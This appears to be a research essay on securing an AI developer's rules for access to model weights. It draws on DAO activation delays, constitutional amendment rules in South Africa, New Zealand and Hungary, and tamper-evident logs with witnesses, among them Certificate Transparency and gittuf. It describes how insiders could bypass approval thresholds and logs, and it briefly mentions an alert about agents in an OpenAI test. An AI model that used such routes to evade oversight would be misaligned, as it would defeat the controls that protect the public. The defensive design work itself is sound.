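Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for proposals whose descriptions didn't match their code. They identified 69 of more than 10,000 executed proposals as malicious and another 475 as irresponsible. The projects have confirmed nine of the malicious ones so far, so the count of 69 depends mostly on the researchers' judgement.

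Their detector runs a new proposal on a simulated copy of the blockchain and lists everything the proposal does. A language model then has to find a passage in the proposal's description that justifies each action. In tests, the detector caught 98.3% of mismatches between descriptions and actions, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. It can run before a vote ends, which shortens the time people need to notice a problem. Someone still has to read the warning and be able to act on it.

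A similar tool could help with the build-tools proposal by reporting that nothing in the proposal's description justified giving 62 more people and agents a route to the weights.

### Applying this to a company's access rules

Anyone can watch a DAO's queue, but an AI developer has good reasons to keep its own private. A spy who saw the pending rule changes could learn who is about to gain access or which weakness the company is about to fix. But far fewer people would watch a private queue, so the developer would have to name people to check it every day, including weekends. It could also notify an outside body that a change to the approval threshold was pending, without revealing which systems were involved.

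A delay can also hold up urgent work. The developer could let restrictions take effect at once, within the limits discussed earlier, and delay only changes that loosen a rule. But some emergencies require looser rules, such as a break-in where outside investigators may need access to protected systems within the hour. Temporary access for named people could go through the ordinary approval process, while permanent changes to who can approve access would still be delayed. This would work only if nobody could keep renewing the temporary access.

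Delays at a company and on a blockchain differ most in who enforces them. On Ethereum, thousands of independent computers won't run a change early. At a company, administrators may control the software that enforces the delay, as with signature checks, and could end the delay early. The delay constrains them only if it is enforced by a system they can't alter. For example, another organisation could hold a key needed to decrypt the weights, and release it only under rules whose waiting period had ended.

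Even Ethereum's rules can be overridden if enough people agree. In 2016, after an attacker stole about $50 million from an organisation called The DAO, most of the community adopted a new version of the blockchain that reversed the theft. Those who objected kept using the original. This took a large public campaign, whereas a chief executive might be able to override a company's rules with one order to an administrator.

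DAO members and users can often leave before a change takes effect. A large group of NounsDAO members who disagreed with its direction, for example, split off and took their share of its treasury. But people who might be harmed by a stolen or misused AI model can't withdraw from the risk. Employees could resign or raise the alarm during the delay, but neither would stop the change. The delay would protect the public only if a person or body that the company's leaders couldn't dismiss had the power to cancel the change and enough time to use it. A 48-hour delay, for example, is too short if an outside board needs a week to meet.

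## Amendment rules in constitutions

A two-day wait is short by the standards of constitutions. In Denmark, parliament must pass an amendment, face a general election and pass the same text again before it goes to a referendum. Countries have tried to control changes to their own basic rules for more than two centuries, and some have left the same gap that lets the hypothetical administrator change three approvals to one.

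### Ways of making a constitution hard to change

Denmark requires two successive parliaments and a referendum to approve a constitutional amendment. Requiring two parliaments works like an activation delay, except that voters can also replace the people who approved the change before it takes effect. In the referendum, the majority in favour must also make up at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote, so if turnout is 60%, at least two-thirds of those voting must vote yes.

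More commonly, constitutions require a supermajority for amendments, such as two-thirds of parliament. This is the counterpart of a higher approval threshold. A governing party must then win over opponents unless it already holds two-thirds of the seats.

Some constitutions make certain clauses unamendable. Germany's forbids any amendment that touches the principles of human dignity or democracy. The US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to lose it. The political theorist Andrew Arato notes in *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011) that neither clause explicitly protects itself from amendment, though lawyers have always assumed that both are protected.

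### South Africa's rule covers itself

South Africa's constitution sets different thresholds for amending different provisions. The table summarises section 74, using the text in acts.co.za's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) and ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 4*.

| Provision to be changed | Votes in the National Assembly | Provinces that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The founding values, and this 75% rule itself | 75% | 6 of 9 |
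| The Bill of Rights | Two-thirds | 6 of 9 |
| Anything else | Two-thirds | 6 of 9, if the change affects the provinces or their council |

The difference between 75% and two-thirds mattered after the 2004 election, when the African National Congress held 279 of the Assembly's 400 seats. That was more than the 267 needed to change the Bill of Rights but fewer than the 300 needed to change the founding values. If the 75% rule hadn't also applied to changes to itself, those 279 members could have used the two-thirds procedure to lower it, provided enough provinces agreed, and then changed the founding values. The Update Framework's root file prevents the same workaround in software updates.

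The rule for amending the Bill of Rights doesn't cover changes to itself, but changing the rule first would probably be no easier than amending the Bill of Rights directly. It would still take two-thirds of the Assembly, and a bill that removed the provinces' vote would affect their council, so six provinces would also have to agree.

Section 74 also requires 30 days' publication before anyone introduces an amendment, and bars unrelated matters from the same bill. A developer could copy both requirements, since a reviewer is more likely to notice a lowered threshold if it isn't mixed in with 40 routine edits.

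### New Zealand's rule doesn't

Section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 protects a short list of provisions, including the length of a parliamentary term, the voting age and the method of voting. Changing any of them requires the votes of 75% of parliament or a majority in a referendum. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported that when a bill contained a clause that would change one of them, the Speaker announced that the clause would need at least 90 votes.

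Section 268 doesn't include itself in the list of provisions it protects. So in a parliament of 120, 61 members could repeal it and then change the voting age. Parliament left this gap on purpose when it first adopted the protection in 1956, because it believed that one parliament can't bind the next.

No government has used the gap, and custom seems to be the main reason. New Zealand's chief electoral officer told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca (2016), that fundamental electoral changes traditionally go to a referendum even where the law doesn't require one. A developer whose staff had similar habits might be safe for years with an unprotected threshold, but it would have no defence against an administrator who ignored those habits.

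People can also disagree about what a protected provision covers. In 2010 New Zealand's parliament took the vote away from all sentenced prisoners by a bare majority. The applicants in *Taylor v AG* argued that the change needed a 75% majority because section 268 protects the provision on who may vote. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in a related case in 2018, holding that the protection covered only the voting age.

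### Hungary's four-fifths rule

Hungary's parliament could amend the country's old constitution with a single two-thirds vote. In 1995 it made the constitution harder to replace by requiring four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new one, but it set no special threshold for repealing that requirement.

In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party and its ally won 52.7% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into 263 of 386 seats. A two-thirds majority required 258 seats, and a four-fifths majority required 309. One month into its term, Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete the four-fifths rule, as the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) told a US government commission. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011 with only the governing coalition's votes, according to the Venice Commission's *Hungary*.

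Arato thought the deletion was probably illegal. He argued that a four-fifths rule is meaningless if two-thirds can delete it, so the sensible reading is that the rule implicitly protected itself. But the parliament of the 1990s had meant the rule to expire, although it had put the expiry date only in an accompanying law. Arato replied that Fidesz wouldn't have needed to repeal a rule that had already lapsed. When he wrote, the opposition hadn't challenged the repeal in court, and the Constitutional Court had already decided that it had no power to review amendments.

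A self-protecting rule would have forced Fidesz to bargain before drafting a new constitution. It might not have saved the old constitution, because a two-thirds majority could still have rewritten it one clause at a time. The old constitution was amended 12 times between May 2010 and the end of 2011, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). A developer could make the same mistake by requiring five approvals to replace its access policy but only two to edit any line of it.

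Any party that won two-thirds of the seats could still amend the constitution. In April 2026 Tisza, a new party that promised to restore the rule of law, did so. Its second set of constitutional changes, in July, removed the president immediately and ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges. The clause removing the president was a single sentence among the "miscellaneous" provisions. The public had five days to comment on the changes. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that removing officials whom Fidesz had chosen alone could be justified, but they criticise the haste and a new 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which affects the opposition most.

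Tisza has promised a more inclusive process for the next constitution. A bill setting out that process is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (Molnár, 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). The bill would create a 40-member body that includes the opposition, universities and civic groups. The political scientist Gábor Török sees restraint in the plan but points out that the body would decide nothing and the government would write the final text (Gábor, 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*).

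A higher threshold is one possible remedy, but Beáta Bakó, in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), prefers a more proportional electoral system, so that one party rarely reaches two-thirds. She also wants the most important changes to require approval from outside parliament, such as a referendum on electoral laws. Tisza said in July that it planned a more proportional system to make single-party two-thirds majorities less likely, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026).

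Bakó also shows how entrenchment can go wrong. Fidesz put pensions, some taxes and other ordinary policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, expecting that a later government with a simple majority would have to keep them.

### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

South Africa's 75% rule governs changes to itself. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that no rule can validly do this. Suppose the hypothetical developer requires exactly four approvals for a rule change and uses that rule to lower the number to two. Ross would set out the change as a deduction:

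1. A rule change is valid if, and only if, four people approve it.
2. Four people have approved a new rule, under which a change is valid if, and only if, two people approve it.
3. Therefore, the new rule is valid.

The new rule contradicts the first line because a change with two approvals is valid under one but not the other. A valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict them, so Ross concluded that the new rule can't get its authority from the old one.

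Ross argued that the problem remains even if the old and new rules apply at different times, because the new rule still gets its authority from the old one, and a deduction fails if someone withdraws a premise halfway through. He proposed instead that an unwritten higher rule authorises the change. That higher rule could never change, because no rule stands above it and, in his view, it can't amend itself.

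Ross also objected that a rule referring to itself has no meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" is meaningful because it refers to other things as well as to itself. Hart's answer to the main puzzle relied on the difference in time. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) develops a similar answer, attributing the puzzle to a form of logic that cannot represent time.

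In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1990) agrees with Ross that self-amendment is contradictory, and finds that attempts to remove the contradiction fail. But he disagrees with Ross about the law, arguing that self-amendment can still be valid because a law is valid if the people and officials who live under it accept it as valid. In *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he reports that 47 US states have used their amendment procedures to change those same procedures, and that no court has ever struck down such a change.

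For software, the time-based answer seems sufficient, because a program can check an edit against the current threshold, save the new threshold and use it from then on. The debate still raises three practical questions.

One question is whether an amendment rule that doesn't mention itself also applies to changes to itself. Hungary had a dispute over this, and the party with the votes settled it in its own favour. South Africa wrote the answer into its rule, and doing so takes only a few words.

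Another question is whether rule-makers can bind their successors forever. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited parliamentary power: "continuing" power, which lets a parliament do anything except give some of that power away, and "self-embracing" power, which lets it limit itself permanently. Suber doubts that any legal limit is permanent in practice, because later generations can stop accepting it. A developer's board that declared a rule unchangeable would face the same difficulty if later directors controlled the staff who run the software.

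The third concerns pairs of rules. Suber describes a "see-saw" method, in which people use one amendment procedure to change a second, then use the second to change the first. At the hypothetical developer, administrators might be able to edit the list of people who approve rule changes, while those people can change what administrators may do. Neither group can rewrite its own rule, but they could loosen both by taking turns. Checking only whether each rule protects itself would miss this.

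### Does formal difficulty reduce amendments?

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the 50 US states and 32 countries. He gave each amendment procedure a difficulty score based on the steps it required. Constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments per year, and longer constitutions had more.

Later work casts doubt on the first result. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used a larger set of national constitutions and added a measure of "amendment culture", meaning a country's willingness to amend at all. They estimated it from how often the country had amended its previous constitution. This measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal difficulty of the procedure did.

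The difficulty of amending a constitution is hard to measure because it depends on who holds the seats. Hungary's two-thirds rule was a serious obstacle to a divided parliament but not to Fidesz with its two-thirds majority, though the rule would get the same score in both cases. Counting amendments is also a crude measure because it ignores their size. Hungary's March 2013 amendment ran to 15 pages, in a 45-page constitution, but counts as one amendment, just as a change to a single date would. Courts can also change what a clause means without any amendment.

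Causation is even harder to establish. A deeply divided country might choose a strict procedure and then rarely amend its constitution because its parties can't agree. The culture measure has a similar weakness, since a country's past amendment rate could reflect its party system or courts as much as its attitudes toward amendment.

If Ginsburg and Melton are right, a developer that loosens its rules whenever a project runs late may gain little by requiring four approvals instead of three. But a constitution depends on officials obeying it, whereas software can block a change that has only three approvals. Formal thresholds may therefore matter more at a company than in a country, as long as nobody can bypass the software.

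Strict amendment rules may also shorten a constitution's life. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied more than 900 constitutions adopted since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than about 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, as did those that were more detailed or involved more groups in the process. A constitution that is too hard to amend may be replaced instead, much as staff may abandon an approval system that is too slow. It's also possible that stable countries can more safely adopt flexible rules, and that their stability is what makes their constitutions last.

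### Where a company differs from a country

The need for a rule to protect itself from change also applies to a company, because it depends only on how the rules fit together. The lifespans and amendment rates of constitutions apply much less well to companies, because constitutions operate alongside courts, a public record and elections.

A determined majority can weaken these safeguards, but in Hungary it took years. Fidesz changed how parliament chose constitutional judges and added four seats to the court, but after three years it had picked only nine of the 15 judges. At an AI developer, a chief executive who can dismiss approvers could replace a majority of them in an afternoon. An approver dismissed for refusing might sue, but courts would not normally review the rule change itself.

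Fidesz rushed amendments through in a few weeks, but it had to publish them, so Scheppele, in the United States, could read every one in the official gazette. A company's changes to its access rules are private unless it discloses them. Hungarian voters also removed Fidesz after 16 years, and its successor could then start undoing the changes. But employees don't elect a company's chief executive, and new leaders cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

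The South African provinces' vote on amendments and the US Senate clause are more useful examples for a developer than any particular voting threshold. The provinces' votes come from people whom a majority in the National Assembly can't simply dismiss, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A developer could give an outside body a vote on any loosening of the rules for its strongest models, and require that body's consent to any change that would remove its vote, replace its members or shorten its time to decide.

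## Records of rule changes that cannot be altered unnoticed

Hungary printed its rule changes in a public gazette. An AI developer can't do that, but it can keep a tamper-evident log of its changes, which lets outsiders detect an altered or deleted entry without reading the rest of the log.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's administrator cuts the approval threshold from three to one at noon and restores it to three at 2 p.m. In an ordinary log, someone with enough rights could delete the entries for both changes that evening.

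### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator rewrites an entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. The administrator could then rewrite every later entry so that the hashes match again. But an auditor who had kept the old chain's last hash would find that it no longer appeared in the new chain.

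Chains are slow to check. To confirm an old entry against the latest hash, the auditor has to work through every entry since.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, remains.

```
            root
          /      \
       AB          CD
      /  \        /  \
     A    B      C    D

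A: Omar joins backup-maintainers    C: approvals cut from 3 to 1
B: test folder relabelled           D: approvals restored to 3
```

Here A is the hash of the first entry, and AB is the hash of A and B joined together. The log's keeper signs the root and the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.

An auditor who has the checkpoint can confirm that the third entry is in the log without seeing the other three:

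1. The auditor hashes the text of the entry to get C.
2. The keeper supplies D, and the auditor hashes C and D together to get CD.
3. The keeper supplies AB, and the auditor hashes AB and CD together to get a root.
4. The auditor compares this root with the signed one. If they match, the entry is in the log.

The inclusion proof consists of D and AB. A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

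An inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest on its subject. If a January entry set the threshold at three and a December entry lowered it, the administrator could still produce the January entry with a valid proof. Somebody has to read the later entries to discover the change.

### Consistency proofs

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. If the log above grows to six entries, the new root is the hash of the old root and EF, which covers the two new entries. An auditor who kept the old root needs only EF to check the new one. If the keeper had removed the third entry, the new root would no longer be computed from the old root, and the keeper couldn't find a substitute for EF that, hashed with the old root, gave the new one.

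Other sizes take a few more hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example in which a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four hashes. For 1,048,576 entries, the maximum is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### Two histories and the witnesses who prevent them

The keeper can still cheat by running two logs. Auditors see a log in which the threshold was always three, while the company's systems use another in which the threshold dropped to one. The keeper only adds entries to each log, so both pass every consistency check. The auditors would discover the trick only by comparing roots with someone who had seen the other log.

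Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the keeper sends each new checkpoint with a proof that it extends the previous one. The witness checks the keeper's signature, confirms that the previous checkpoint matches its own record, and verifies the proof. It then saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped countersignature. An honest witness will therefore never sign two conflicting histories of the same log.

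Suppose everyone who relies on the log demands countersignatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. To maintain two histories, the keeper needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness signs only one history, so the keeper needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses who sign both. The log can keep operating as long as no more than *n* − *k* witnesses are offline or refuse to sign.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for two histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
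|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 2 |

The first rule fails even if every witness is honest, because the keeper can show one history to three of them and another to three others. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains open-source cryptography software, suggests that ordinary users can accept three signatures of ten if monitors, who read the log for suspicious entries, require eight. Three and eight add up to more than ten, so any three witnesses and any eight must have at least one in common. But that witness has to be honest, and the protocol's designers hadn't settled how monitors would collect the extra signatures.

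The keeper could also show monitors an old checkpoint, which is genuine but omits the newest entries. Anyone who checks the times on the countersignatures can detect this. Valsorda's own demonstration, a directory of encryption keys, at first left out that check.

### Certificate Transparency and Symantec

The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real google.com. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that site owners can spot any they didn't request.

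In September 2015, Google learned from the logs that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had prepared a google.com certificate that Google hadn't requested, as SecurityWeek reported. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015) wrote in a Google post, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, that Google found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work" in the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for 76 existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains, so its first count had missed more than 99% of the total.

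According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the practice had run since 2009. Some testing staff could use old tools to request certificates without review, and the staff who were supposed to verify requests didn't always complete the checks when a request came from a colleague. A developer would worry about the same weaknesses in its own approval process.

The google.com certificate appeared in the logs because Chrome had required logging for its type, extended validation, since January 2015. Chrome didn't yet require logging for other types, and Sleevi thought broader logging might have exposed the problem sooner. Google required logging for all new Symantec certificates from June 2016. After further problems, browser makers agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates.

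Logs can also fail by accident. IPng Networks, which runs several certificate logs, retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into its tree. An operator can't correct such a log unnoticed, so it has to start a new one. A dishonest operator could claim a similar bug to discard records it wants to hide, so a replacement should begin with the old log's final checkpoint, countersigned by the witnesses.

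### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Public witnesses exist, but many are still experimental or depend on one another. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that custodians look after in different places, all operated by one Google team, TrustFabric. In April 2026, Google's other witnesses were still for testing and staging while it prepared a production version. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists testing and staging witnesses.

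Sigsum, a free logging system, has a policy meant for real use that includes two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the three companies running the witnesses have the same parent company. If that parent turned dishonest, it would control all three witnesses' signatures.

Valsorda's demonstration requires two of three witnesses, and his organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. By the arithmetic above, one dishonest witness is enough to support two histories, so Geomys could do this with the witness it runs. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but an AI developer shouldn't be a witness to its own log.

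### gittuf's signed rules for code repositories

Most companies that use policy as code rely on a hosting site such as GitHub to enforce reviews. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out that the review settings are stored in the site's database. When someone switches a required review off and on again, as a script did for ten seconds at Manji's startup, the only record is in a log that the site controls.

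gittuf, a free tool, keeps signed review rules inside the repository along with a hash chain of every change to a branch, approval or rule. Each developer's computer checks the chain independently. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, give an example in which a new rule adds a second approval. gittuf checks the rule change against the old rules and later edits against the new ones, so it rejects the next edit with only one approval. An auditor can replay the whole history this way, applying the rules in force at each point.

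A repository's owners can require several signatures for a rule change. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes a simpler scheme, used by the software system Guix, in which each edit must be signed with one of the keys listed in the previous version. Anyone who steals one of those keys can therefore change the list.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues examined seven past attacks on code repositories and concluded that gittuf could have protected against all of them. In one, an attacker took over an administrator's account at the Gentoo project, removed the other developers and added malicious code. The analysis is plausible, but gittuf's designers did it without replaying the attacks. They also left out thefts of code, which gittuf isn't meant to stop.

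In tests on two large projects, Git and Kubernetes, gittuf increased storage by less than 4% and took under 0.6 seconds to check each update. Checking 1,000 Kubernetes updates with rules for individual folders took almost seven minutes, which is reasonable for an auditor but annoying for a developer catching up on missed updates.

Bloomberg was testing gittuf on its internal code host when the paper appeared. The project has since moved up from "sandbox" to "incubating" status at the Open Source Security Foundation, according to the foundation's *From Sandbox to Incubating*.

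gittuf could protect the files that contain an AI developer's access rules, but it can't control who reads the weights. It gives full protection only if every contributor uses it. It also isn't designed to stop a hosting site from serving an old copy, on the assumption that software developers who talk to each other every day would notice. If the rule files change only twice a week, an old copy might go unnoticed for days.

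### A log for an AI developer's access rules

The hypothetical developer would need to record every kind of rule change, not only edits to rule files.

| What to log | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Access rules and approval thresholds | A cut from three to one, even if someone reversed it |
| Approver lists and role membership | A replaced approver |
| Asset labels, and each model's parent | Restricted weights relabelled "internal" |
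| Hourly snapshots of live permissions | A grant made outside the rule files |
| The log's own settings | A removed witness |

The snapshots would come from the drift detector. Each entry should also identify who approved the change.

The developer could publish hashes of these entries instead of the entries themselves, but a short entry is easy to guess from a plain hash. If an entry contains only an approval threshold, a spy can hash "1", "2", "3" and so on until one matches. The developer should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. To let an auditor verify an entry, the developer reveals the text and the random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the published hash.

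Auditors also need to find every entry about one asset. Valsorda solved a similar problem with email addresses in his directory by using a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but others can check. The developer could use one to replace "restricted weights" with the same meaningless code in every relevant entry. An auditor given the code and its proof could then find all the entries, while a spy would see only that some unnamed asset had changed. Frequent changes might still reveal that something was happening, so the developer could publish on a fixed schedule and add dummy entries.

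Valsorda warns that a keeper who loses the original text looks exactly like one who is hiding it. The developer should save each entry's text and random number before publishing its hash, and keep a copy that its administrators can't delete. Otherwise someone could shorten the retention period, as Nickolas Sharp did, and outsiders would know that an entry's text was missing but not what it was.

Witnesses see only hashes, so even a rival developer could serve as one without learning any secrets. A university, a government institute and an independent evaluator such as METR could also serve. If five of seven witnesses must sign each version of the log, the keeper would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions signed, so no single owner should run more than two. At least one monitor would also need the right to open entries, because witnesses don't check whether a change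 was sensible.

Parts of this design already exist. Ferraiuolo and colleagues proposed "policy transparency" in 2022, according to Yelgundhalli and colleagues. It puts security policies into a log of this kind and was originally meant for software supply chains. Bloomberg's trial of gittuf applies the idea inside a company, though to code. Anthropic's plan to gather logs of its critical AI development in one place would provide many of the records this design needs. Outside countersignatures would be a natural addition, since keeping the logs together also makes them easier to alter.

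### Changes that never reach the log

Even a perfect log cannot reveal a change that the administrator never recorded. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem because browsers can refuse certificates that lack proof of logging. The developer's permission system could likewise refuse any rule change without a countersigned log entry. In Valsorda's system, collecting countersignatures adds less than a second. If too many witnesses were offline, the permission system could still accept emergency restrictions while holding back changes that loosen a rule.

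However, Symantec didn't control Chrome, whereas the developer's administrators may control the permission system and so could skip this check like any other. The hourly snapshots might still reveal the change, but if someone fed the detector false readings, the log would preserve those.

### Entries that nobody acts on

A recorded change may still cause damage before anyone reads the entry, and the log would then only help establish who made the damage possible.

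People also ignore records. According to Symantec's 2015 audits, unauthorised employees could issue certificates and the company had failed to review its system logs. Mozilla received those audits and, by its own account, didn't object at the time. OpenAI's staff likewise let their test continue after an alert about the agents in it.

Symantec eventually faced consequences because browser makers could stop accepting its certificates. A monitor who found that an AI developer had lowered its approval threshold would need comparable power, such as control of the decryption key held outside the company, described earlier.
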